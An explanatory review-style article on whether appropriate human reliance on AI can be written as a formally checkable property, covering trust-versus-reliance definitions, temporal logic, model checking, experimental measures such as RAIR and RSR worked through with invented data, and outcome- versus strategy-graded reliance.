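# Can appropriate human reliance be written as a checkable property of an AI system?

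## What do appropriate reliance and a checkable property mean?

Appropriate reliance on an AI system means acting on its output when, and only when, that is warranted. The idea predates chatbots and comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, where early cases involved autopilots, ship navigation and paper mills. A checkable property, a notion from computer science, is a statement about a system that is exact enough for someone to prove or test whether it is true. It is not obvious that appropriate reliance can be written as such a property, because the behaviour is partly the software's and partly the user's.

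A criminal appeal in New Mexico illustrates the stakes. In *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, Scarcella (2026) reported for Reuters that the defence lawyer Stephen Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials to get a summary of his client's trial. The brief he then filed contained testimony from witnesses who do not exist, including police officers. In September 2026 the state's supreme court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to a disciplinary board. According to the court's order, as described in Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), Aarons admitted that he had verified neither the factual claims nor the legal authorities before signing. The brief included four invented witnesses, attributed false testimony to three other people and misrepresented two of the court's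 earlier decisions.

### Trust, reliance and the four combinations

Aarons told the justices he had presumed that ChatGPT would generate "a bulletproof summary". He trusted ChatGPT to do this, and he relied on it when he signed and filed the brief. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". It treats reliance as a behaviour, following a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

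Trust and reliance do not always go together. Operators who trust a machine may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also think little of a system and still have to rely on it, like a clerk whose employer has bought the tool and dismissed the colleague who used to do the work. Reliance is easier to check than trust because an act such as filing a document leaves a timestamped record, whereas researchers have to infer an attitude from questionnaires or from the very behaviour it was supposed to explain.

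In *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, Liao treats reliance as an observable action, the choice to adopt an AI output. There are four cases, depending on whether the person adopts the output and whether the output is good.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user relies on it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The user does not rely on it** | Underreliance | Appropriate non-reliance |

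Aarons's brief belongs at the top right. If ChatGPT's summary had been accurate, the brief would belong at the top left, even though Aarons had still filed it without checking. The table does not record whether the user checked the AI's output, and researchers disagree about whether that is a defect.

Overreliance in this sense describes a single decision, whereas automation bias is a tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. One bad brief cannot establish a tendency, because that requires comparing how the same people perform with good and bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes such a comparison by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the product's credibility,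 and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No AI produced the suggestions, and the experimenters chose how many would be wrong, so the results measure how much supposed AI advice can influence trained readers, not how often such errors occur in a clinic.

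The radiologists followed bad advice, which psychologists call an error of commission. Automation bias also produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

Much of this vocabulary dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, which they trace largely to false alarms. Designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is, so most of the alarms are false and operators stop attending to them. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without regard for how well people will perform the rest of the job. Lee and See added examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation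 system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See's remedy was to design for trust that matches what the automation can do, a match they call calibration.

### What makes a property checkable

A checkable property needs an exact statement, quantities that someone can observe, and a procedure for deciding whether the property holds. "This assistant is trustworthy" has none of these. The California Court of Appeal came much closer in *Noland v. Land* (2025) when it warned that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified". The court published that warning after counsel filed an opening brief in which AI tools had fabricated 21 of the 23 case quotations.

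That rule is nearly exact, and it concerns what lawyers do. It avoids the hard part of appropriate reliance because it doesn't depend on how likely the AI is to be right. A lawyer who files an unread citation breaks the rule even if the citation is correct. The court could reasonably require this, but in most uses of an assistant, verifying everything would cancel the time savings that were the reason for using it. Even this rule is hard to check, because a log can show that a lawyer opened a case but can hardly show that the lawyer read it.

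Computer scientists write rules of this kind in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. "Always" means at every moment of a run, so one violation refutes the claim. "Eventually" means at some moment, now or later, with no deadline. "With probability at least *q*" means that if the system were started afresh many times, the statement would come true in at least that share of the runs. Some temporal logics, such as PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic), add operators for what a user believes and whom the user trusts.

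One way to check a property is model checking, in which an algorithm decides whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a formula. Suppose an AI assistant drafts a brief for a lawyer, who files it without reading it with probability 0.1 and checks it with probability 0.9. The check clears the draft for filing with probability 0.7 and finds an error with probability 0.3, in which case the lawyer asks the assistant for a new draft. To test the formula "always, no unchecked brief reaches the court", the algorithm searches the states that the model can reach, finds the path from draft straight to filing, and returns it as a counterexample.

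A weaker formula, "with probability at least 0.9, the brief that reaches the court is a checked one", is false even though the lawyer checks nine drafts in ten, because every new draft is another chance to skip the check. Let *p* be the probability that the process, starting from a draft, ends in a checked filing. Then *p* = 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3*p*), which gives *p* = 0.63/0.73, or about 0.86. "Eventually the lawyer files something" is true with probability 1, although it fails on one endless run in which drafting and checking repeat forever. These results are certain for the model, but the 0.1 chance of skipping the check is made up, and someone would have to measure it in a real application.

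A controlled experiment tests reliance by measuring what people do. Suppose the requirement is that lawyers adopt at most a quarter of false summaries. An experimenter gives 50 lawyers 20 summaries each and plants an invented witness in four of the 20, which makes 200 occasions for overreliance. The lawyers adopt the false summary on 70 of them, or 35%. If the 200 decisions were independent, the margin of error would be about seven points either way, and the requirement would fail. The true margin is wider because one lawyer's four decisions will tend to resemble each other. The experiment's result is statistical and applies to similar lawyers doing similar tasks. The experimenter can obtain it only because planting the errors provides the ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the user and the AI. What to count, and as a share of what, is a separate question.

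Runtime monitoring needs neither the model nor the planted errors. A monitor is a program that reads the trace of a run, its recorded sequence of events, during the run. Suppose the rule is that the lawyer must open the trial transcript after receiving a summary and before filing the brief. When the summary arrives, the monitor reports "undecided". If the lawyer then files without opening the transcript, it reports "violated"; if the lawyer opens the transcript and then files, it reports "satisfied" for that brief. These verdicts are about a real user's work, but they cover only the events in the log, and this log contains no evidence about whether the summary was true.

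### The sentence to be checked

In everyday language, the requirement is that *the user relies on the assistant only when it is likely correct*. Someone must define four of the expressions in that sentence before any of the three procedures can be applied to it.

"Only when" requires the assistant to be likely correct whenever the user relies on it, but requires nothing when the user does not. A lawyer who never opens ChatGPT therefore meets the requirement perfectly. Liao's wording is "when and only when", which also requires the user to accept good output. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu ask for both in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers. If the user must always meet the requirement, a single lapse is enough to fail it, and if they need only meet it with some probability, someone has to pick the number. A user who accepts everything from a highly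 accurate system will nearly always be relying on a right answer, but Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate, because the user is merely complying and has not told good advice from bad.

The word "relies" also needs defining. In the older experiments, a person either accepted or rejected a classification. Lee and See already warned that this was a simplification to keep the discussion tractable. With a language model, as Liao notes, a user can adopt a whole text, adopt parts of it, edit it, or take only a theme from it. In some cases, the text doesn't show whether the user relied on the assistant. A lawyer who had already reached the same conclusion agrees with the assistant without obviously relying on it. In an error of omission, the user relies on the assistant not having raised a problem, so there is no output to adopt.

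On the meaning of "correct", Passi and colleagues observe that most if not all studies assume a known right answer and an output that is either wholly right or wholly wrong. The fabrications in *Noland* don't fit that assumption well. Most of the cases to which counsel attributed quotations exist, but the quotations do not, and a real case with a false quotation could count as one wrong output or as a right one and a wrong one. A court can at least look the case up. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points to life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments, where people also defer to language models but no clear benchmark exists. Liao gives the example of a cover letter written by an AI. The job seeker wants it to be persuasive, the employer wants it to be factual, and rival applicants care whether it is fair.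 Liao doubts that there is a single correct way to settle such differences.

"Likely" may be the least clear of the four. It could refer to the user's belief, to a confidence that the assistant reports, or to how often the assistant is right. How often it is right depends on the class of questions chosen, and ChatGPT's record on summaries in general may be a poor guide to its record on murder trials. It is also unclear how high the probability must be. Liao presents a simple model of the choice. Let *m* be the user's estimate of the probability that the assistant is right and *h* the user's estimate of being right unaided, with a reward *R* for a right answer and a loss *L* for a wrong one. Relying has an expected value of *mR* − (1 − *m*)*L*, and not relying has an expected value of *hR* − (1 − *h*)*L*. The difference is (*m* − *h*)(*R* + *L*), so the user should rely whenever *m* exceeds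 *h*, whatever the stakes. On this account, someone who expects to be right 30% of the time unaided should follow an assistant they expect to be right 40% of the time, though few people would describe such an assistant as likely correct.

The model also leaves out the option of checking, which is what Aarons should have done. Suppose that a check takes effort worth *c* and always finds the right answer. Checking is then better than unverified reliance whenever *c* is smaller than (1 − *m*)(*R* + *L*), so the stakes now matter. When a client is serving a life sentence, *L* is enormous, and even a summary with a 99% chance of being right may need checking before anyone files it.

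## How do experiments measure whether reliance was appropriate?

Most experimenters use questions with known answers. They usually have participants answer each question twice, before and after seeing the AI's answer, to distinguish relying on the AI from merely agreeing with it.

### Two answers to every question

Researchers call this design the judge-advisor system, and they first used it to study how people take advice from other people. The judge makes the decision, and the advisor only offers an opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues recount that studies with an AI as the advisor multiplied around 2020.

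*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment, in which 200 people judged hotel reviews, half of them fake. Participants first read a review, judged whether it was genuine and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's verdict, and half of them also saw which words had influenced it most. Finally, they judged the review again, keeping or changing their first answer. Each person did this for 16 reviews without learning which answers were right, and earned 12 cents for each correct answer. The experimenters knew which reviews were fake because crowd workers had written those for an earlier research project.

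The person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the first answer and the AI's answer are both right or both wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), a study of disease screening, does the same because matching answers are no evidence of reliance. In the remaining four, the person has to choose between their own answer and the AI's.

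### One thousand invented decisions

The figures in this example are invented. A user answers 1,000 yes/no questions. After each answer, the assistant shows its own answer, labeled as high or low confidence, and the user may then switch.

| User's first answer and assistant's answer | Confidence label | Questions | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | High | 500 | 450 | 50 |
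| Same | Low | 180 | 140 | 40 |
| Different | High | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| Different | Low | 120 | 40 | 80 |

The assistant is right on 800 questions, or 80%. Each question is yes/no, so when the user and the assistant disagree, one of them must be right. The user's first answers are therefore right on 700 questions, or 70%, made up of 590 where both are right and 110 where only the user is.

When the assistant agrees, the user always keeps the answer. When it disagrees, the user switches in 147 of the 210 cases when the assistant is right and in 55 of the 110 when it is wrong. The final answers are right on 792 questions, or 79.2%. These are the 590 on which the user and the assistant agreed on the right answer, the 147 on which the user switched to the right answer, and the 55 on which the user kept a right answer when the assistant was wrong.

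If the experimenter had recorded only the user's final answers, the record would contain 882 answers that match the assistant's, 737 of them right, and 118 that differ, 55 of them right. An expert who ignored the assistant and happened to give the same final answers would leave the same record. Nobody could tell from it that the user changed 202 answers after seeing the assistant's and the expert changed none.

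The shorter record also makes the assistant look more harmful than it was. Of the 145 wrong answers in it that match the assistant's, the user had given 90 before seeing any advice. Schemmer and colleagues see this as an ethical issue as well as a statistical one, since it matters whether the AI caused a person's error or the person would have erred anyway.

Asking people for a first answer, however, can change the behaviour being measured. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", techniques that push people to think before they accept advice. One of the three techniques, meant to reduce overreliance, had people decide before they saw the AI's answer. An experiment with this design may therefore find less overreliance than occurs in ordinary use, where people may not come up with their own answer first.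 The New Mexico lawyer, for example, never wrote his own summary to compare with ChatGPT's.

The first answer may not be fully independent of the AI either. Von Felten and colleagues noticed that, over repeated trials, interacting with the AI could influence the answers people gave before seeing its next piece of advice.

### From counts to ratios

The simplest measures use only the user's and the AI's answers, so they work even when nobody knows the right answer. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. For the invented user, it is 882/1,000, or 0.88. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the AI's answer, which is 202/320, or 0.63. Both measure how much the user relies on the assistant, but not whether that reliance was appropriate.

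For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who values a used car at $8,000, sees an AI's estimate of $10,000 and settles on $9,500 has moved three quarters of the way, so the weight is 0.75. (The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis swaps the numerator and denominator of this fraction.) On a yes/no question, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and its average over all disagreements is the switch fraction. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so it too can't measure reliance when the person and the AI initially agree.

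Schemmer and colleagues brought in the truth with two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right = 147/210 = 0.70

RSR = right answers kept against the AI's wrong one / cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong = 55/110 = 0.50

Ideally both would be 1. Schemmer and colleagues doubt anyone will achieve this in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could learn to spot.

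The two ratios have to be read together. A user who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a user who never switches has the reverse. Someone who tosses a coin at each disagreement scores about 0.5 on both. Switching to right advice more often than to wrong advice, here 70% of the time against 50%, is evidence of judgment. If the invented user had switched at the same overall rate of 63% regardless of who was right, about 763 final answers would have been right instead of 792, so the user's ability to tell good advice from bad added about 29 right answers.

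Researchers don't agree on how to combine the two measures. Ibrahim and colleagues found that some studies add them, some take a ratio and some keep them as a pair. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies the two-answer design to advice from a language model, divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. The invented user scores 0.70/0.50, or 1.4. But a user who switched much less often, in only 59 of the 210 cases and 22 of the 110, would also score about 1.4 while getting just 73.7% of the final answers right. Keeping the pair avoids this problem but leaves no single number to compare with a threshold.

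An experiment's result also depends on what the experimenter divides by. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) found that participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read a language model's analysis. It classed a change from wrong to right as helpful and a change from right to wrong as harmful. The invented user makes 55 harmful changes, which is 5.5% of all 1,000 questions but half of the 110 occasions on which a harmful change was possible.

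Real people seem to stick to their own answers more than the invented user does. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten data sets from fields such as skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, with more than 41,000 judgments in all. People and AI disagreed in about 33% of cases, close to the 32% in the invented data. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the invented user would have got 74.9% of answers right, well below the assistant's 80%. Berger and colleagues attribute the shortfall to people's poor ability to tell right advice from wrong and, separately, to their following advice too rarely overall.

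### One user, several verdicts

With these numbers, an experimenter can test the requirement that the user relies on the assistant only when it is likely correct. Suppose "likely correct" means that at least 80% of the answers on which the user relied were right. The user passes if relying means giving the same final answer as the assistant, since 737 of those 882 answers (83.6%) were right, but fails if it means switching to the assistant's answer, since 147 of those 202 answers (72.8%) were right.

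Counting only switches isolates the decisions that the assistant demonstrably affected, but it leaves out every case in which the assistant's agreement reassured a user who would otherwise have checked again. As many as 90 of the invented user's errors may be of that kind. Counting all shared answers includes those cases, but it also credits the user with 590 answers that were right before the assistant appeared. It is also easy to inflate. Adding 100 simple questions that the user and the assistant both get right would raise the pass mark from 83.6% to 85.2% without any change in how the user treats advice, while the 72.8% would stay the same.

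Schemmer and colleagues use a different test for the final verdict. They call reliance appropriate if the person with the AI is more accurate than the person alone and the AI alone. The invented user, at 79.2%, beats the 70% but not the 80%, and so fails. For this data set, the condition is

590 + 210 × RAIR + 110 × RSR > 800

With RSR at 0.50, nine more switches to right answers would satisfy the condition. The user gets eight fewer answers right in 1,000 than the assistant does. That difference could easily be due to chance, so a careful experimenter would hesitate to report either that the condition is met or that it isn't.

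This test depends on which questions the experimenter picks. The AI in the hotel review study was 86% accurate in general, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews on which it was right exactly half the time, to observe enough errors. With a random sample of reviews, participants would have had to beat about 86%. Even with the selected reviews, they did not meet the test, because their final accuracy was not significantly better than their accuracy without the AI.

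Other researchers look for a sign that people accept too much. According to Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, the field has no agreed normal rate of acceptance, and they list three criteria for calling it excessive:

- People accept the AI's suggestions more often than the AI is right. The invented user ends up with the assistant's answer 88.2% of the time, and the assistant is right 80% of the time, so this is excessive.
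- People accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The user accepts 72.5% of the wrong ones (145 of 200) and 92.1% of the right ones (737 of 800), so this is not excessive.
- People accept wrong suggestions that contradict their own right answer more often than right suggestions that correct their own wrong answer. The rates are 50% and 70%, so this is not excessive either.

Comparing a user's acceptance rate with the assistant's accuracy can make a user who handles advice perfectly count as too accepting. Suppose the user had resolved all 320 disagreements correctly, with a RAIR and an RSR of 1. The final answers would match the assistant's on the 680 questions where they agreed from the start and on the 210 disagreements where the assistant was right, or 89% of the time. This exceeds the assistant's 80% accuracy because the user and the assistant independently made the same errors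 on some questions. If the experimenter counts only disagreements, the original user accepts 63.1% of the assistant's answers, while the assistant is right 65.6% of the time, so the same criterion counts that user as not accepting enough.

The other two criteria have a different weakness. A user who accepted 71% of wrong suggestions and 72% of right ones would pass the second, despite barely being able to tell them apart.

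*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) objects that RAIR and RSR describe how a person used the AI but don't show whether the task still got done when the AI was wrong. On the 200 questions where the invented assistant is wrong, the user's first answers are right 110 times and the final answers only 55 times. For a hospital or an airline, that drop may matter more than any of the ratios. All these measures score a decision by its outcome. That approach is open to dispute, because a user can have good reason to follow advice that turns out to be wrong.

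### Three views in the literature

To learn which definitions researchers use, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 peer-reviewed experiments, out of 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. They sorted the experiments into three views. Ten take the Traditional view, which compares the AI's answer with the person's final answer and ignores the person's first answer. Ten take the Appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two take the Dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, in which the AI's influence on the user can be beneficial or detrimental.

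The table applies their labels to the invented data. It omits two combinations that never occur in the data, in which the user abandons an answer that the assistant also gave.

| First answer | Assistant | Final answer | Questions | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 590 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 90 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
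| Wrong | Right | Right | 147 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 63 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 55 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 55 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

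Even the meaning of "overreliance" differs between columns. In the Dominance view, a user who rightly gives up a wrong answer shows "beneficial over-reliance", which would be a contradiction in the other two views.

Like the labels, the overreliance rate depends on which definition is used. In the Traditional view, the user overrelies on 145 of the assistant's 200 wrong answers, or 72.5%. In the Appropriateness view, the user overrelies in 55 of 110 cases, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula that divides the same 55 cases by all 320 disagreements, or 17%. A regulator who capped overreliance at 20% would have to specify which of these rates the cap applied to.

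The Dominance view uses odds ratios. Its measure of automation bias compares the odds of wrongly giving up a right answer with the odds of rightly keeping one. A value above 1 means that the AI's influence is harmful on balance. The invented user gives up 55 right answers and keeps 55, so the value is 1. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that a value above 1 always corresponds to an RSR below 0.5. The two views therefore measure the same thing on different scales. The choice between the Traditional view and the other two matters more, because it determines whether the experimenter needs the user's first answer.

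Twenty of the 22 studies used the two-answer design at least in part. Sixteen reported final accuracy, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, although underreliance was the larger problem in the data that Berger and colleagues combined.

The participants are a more serious limitation. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, and only two recruited people with experience of the field or of AI. Seven studies used a simulated AI. The tasks included telling bird species apart, solving mazes and predicting incomes, and in nearly half of the studies the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. A RAIR from such an experiment may be sound enough for comparing two interfaces, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a lawyer or a radiologist will do with an assistant at work, where the stakes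 are higher and the person knows the subject.

### When the two ratios move apart

Designers often hope that people will judge an AI's advice better if they can see the reasons for it. Casolin and colleagues tested this with 274 people, who identified birds in 12 photographs. Each participant named the species with the help of reference pictures, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12. One group saw only the AI's answer. The other groups also saw the parts of the image that had influenced that answer, two similar images from the AI's training data, or both.

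| What participants saw with the AI's answer | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar images | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw both highlighting and similar images accepted more right advice and more wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Their RAIR was about nine points higher and their RSR was 16 points lower. The evidence is stronger for the fall in RSR. In the groups that saw similar images, with or without highlighting, RSR was between 1 and 25 points lower (95% confidence interval) than in the group that saw no explanation. RAIR in those groups was clearly higher than in the group that saw highlighting alone, but Casolin and colleagues do not show that it was higher than in the group that saw no explanation.

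The similar images could be presented as a success if only RAIR were reported, but RSR alone would count against them. By Schemmer and colleagues' accuracy test, all four groups relied appropriately, even the one that gave up right answers most often, because each group was more accurate than both the AI (58%) and its own first answers. When Casolin and colleagues separated strong participants from weak ones, only the strong participants who saw no explanation still passed, and the evidence for that was weak. The weak participants improved but did not become more accurate than the AI, while the strong participants in the other groups were already more accurate than the AI and gained little from its advice.

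The study also exposed a problem with the ratios. Schemmer and colleagues had pooled all participants' decisions, which gives more weight to people who make more mistakes at first. Suppose one person has a single chance to adopt right advice and declines it, and another has a single chance and takes it. The pooled RAIR is 1/2. If the second person had started with two wrong answers and corrected both, the pooled RAIR would be 2/3, although the two people's own RAIRs would still be 0 and 1. Casolin and colleagues therefore calculated the ratios for each person and averaged them. But someone who never has a relevant disagreement with the AI then has a ratio of 0/0, which they set to 50% by convention. With only 12 questions per person, this could well happen, and it pulls the averages towards 50%.

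Results also vary between tasks. In the hotel review experiment, highlighting the influential words raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9% and left RSR almost unchanged, at 71.9% and 69.5%. In the bird experiment, people who saw highlighting had a lower RAIR than those who saw no explanation, but not significantly. Casolin and colleagues suggest the results may differ because one task was a two-way judgment about text and the other was a choice among many species.

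A more recent experiment suggests that greater openness can simply make advice more persuasive. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, and others also saw what the AI concluded from each source separately. The experimenters set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the verdict was right. People who saw the sources agree still followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Seeing the sources disagree did not change what people did.

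The participants who saw the separate conclusions scored somewhat higher on a combined measure of appropriate reliance, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When an AI is right three times in four, people can raise such a score just by agreeing with it more often. Mishra and colleagues had to analyse the right and wrong advice separately to see that nobody had got better at telling them apart.

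## Should reliance be judged by the outcome or by what the user could know?

Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of question, and a user working alone would be right 70% of the time. The user adopts one of the assistant's answers, and it turns out to be wrong. This is overreliance if judged by the outcome. But the user chose the option that was more likely to be right, and nothing on the screen marked this answer as an exception. Over 1,000 such questions, the user would get about 50 wrong by following the assistant and about 300 wrong by ignoring it.

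"Rely on the assistant when it is correct" and "rely on it when it is likely correct" are different properties. A user who relies on an answer that was likely correct but turns out to be wrong breaks the first rule and follows the second. A user who adopts a wild guess that happens to be correct follows the first and breaks the second.

### Grading the result or the strategy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the two standards outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. By the strategy-graded standard, people rely appropriately if they accept the AI's recommendation when they can expect the AI to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise.

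Fok and Weld prefer this standard because outcomes are known too late to guide anyone's decision. If we judge by outcome, a patient who chose the best doctor in the world chose wrongly if the treatment failed. Judging by outcome can also produce opposite verdicts on identical decisions. Suppose two people with the same financial details apply for loans, the AI rates both as unlikely to default, and only one repays. A loan officer who relied on the AI both times would be judged right once and wrong once.

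Reliance is easier to check when it is graded by outcome. An experimenter who knows the right answer can grade a single decision this way, whereas grading it by expectation requires first estimating how often the user and the AI are right in similar cases. Luck also matters less when comparing two groups that answer the same questions, because both face the same unpredictable errors.

Researchers have not settled on one standard. All three views that Raees and Papangelis found in use grade decisions by outcome. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance by expectation, as relying on a language model beyond its "warranted capabilities", but they also include accepting incorrect outputs, which is a matter of outcome. To count overreliance in a public database of AI incidents, they look for people who relied on a system without adequate verification. The New Mexico lawyer fails the tests of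 expectation, outcome and verification. A lawyer who files an unread AI summary that happens to be accurate fails only some of these tests, because the summary was correct.

Judging by expectation also requires deciding what information the expectation should rest on. Fok and Weld list several possibilities. If it rests only on past accuracy, the user should always follow the AI or never follow it, and the two together can't do better than the better one alone. They can do better if the user also considers details of the case. For example, photographers let a camera set the exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to err. The user can also consider the recommendation itself. A user who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms may accept its positive findings but examine its negative ones.

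The list leaves out what a user could find out by checking. Aarons may have thought ChatGPT's summary was likely to be right, but he had the trial transcript to check it against. Whether he could have known that the witnesses were invented depends on whether "could know" covers only what he had read or also what he could have looked up.

### Separating how often from when

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns strategy-graded reliance into quantities that an experimenter can calculate. The person first acts as a recommender, answering before they see the AI's answer, and then as a decision-maker, choosing between the two answers. A scoring rule gives each choice a payoff that depends on the truth.

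The reliance level is the switch fraction from the previous section: how often the decision-maker chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. To find out what the level should be, Guo and colleagues imagine a rational decision-maker. She knows how often each party is right given the signals in front of her, such as the question and the two answers, but she does not know the truth in the case at hand. They then compare four average payoffs:

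- The *rational baseline*, R₀, is the payoff from always following the same party, whichever is better on average.
- The *rational benchmark*, R, is the payoff from choosing, in each case, the answer with the higher expected payoff given the signals. Nobody who chooses between the two answers on those signals can do better on average.
- The *mis-reliant rational benchmark*, Rₘ, is the payoff of a rational decision-maker who must adopt the AI's answer exactly as often as the real user did, but may pick the cases. She ranks the disagreements by the AI's expected advantage and adopts its answers from the top of the list.
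- The *behavioural performance*, B, is what the real user achieved.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that combining the person and the AI can add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from adopting the AI's answer too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from adopting it in the wrong cases. Users overrely if they adopt the AI's answer more often than a rational user would, and underrely if they adopt it less often. Guo and colleagues measure the loss in payoff because relying at the wrong rate can be harmless. For example, if the person and the AI are both guessing, every reliance level does equally well.

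### The 1,000 decisions by this standard

Suppose the signals in the invented data are the user's first answer, the assistant's answer and the assistant's confidence label, and that a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores none. When the user and the assistant agree, the user has no choice to make, and the shared answer is right in 590 cases. When they disagree and the label is high, the assistant is right in 170 of 200 cases, so the rational choice is to switch to its answer. When they disagree and the label is low, the assistant is right in only 40 of 120 cases and the user is right in the other 80, so the rational choice is to keep the first answer.

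| Quantity | How it arises | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follow the assistant | 0.800 |
| Rational benchmark | (590 + 170 + 80) / 1,000 | 0.840 |
| Rational reliance level | 200 of 320 disagreements | 0.625 |
| User's reliance level | 202 of 320 disagreements | 0.631 |
| Benchmark at the user's reliance level | Switch on all 200 high labels and 2 low ones | 0.839 |
| User's performance | 792 right answers | 0.792 |

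The user relies on the assistant two more times than the rational decision-maker does. Each extra switch on a low label replaces a two-thirds chance of being right with a one-third chance, so together they lose an expected two thirds of a correct answer. Combination could add at most 40 correct answers, so the reliance loss is about 2%. The discrimination loss is (839.3 − 792)/40, or about 118%. The losses add up to 120% because the user loses all 40 available answers and ends up eight below the baseline.

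This user relies about as often as they should, but sometimes in the wrong cases. The data do not show how many switches were to answers with each label. If the user knew only the label, 147 right switches out of 202 is about what we would expect if they adopted 154 high-confidence answers and 48 low-confidence ones. They would then have refused 46 answers they should have adopted and adopted 48 they should have refused. These two kinds of mistake almost cancel out in the reliance level, but both reduce the number of right answers.

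The rational decision-maker gets imperfect scores when judged by outcome, with a RAIR of 170/210 (0.81) and an RSR of 80/110 (0.73). She gives up a right answer for a wrong one 30 times, or on 27% of the occasions when she could. If a regulator calculated overreliance this way and capped it at 20%, even the best possible use of this assistant would break the rule.

### Three experiments reanalysed

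Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In the earliest, from 2019, Lai and Tan asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews with varying amounts of help from an AI. They concluded that people made better decisions and trusted the AI more when it gave them more information. People did best when they saw both its verdict and its accuracy.

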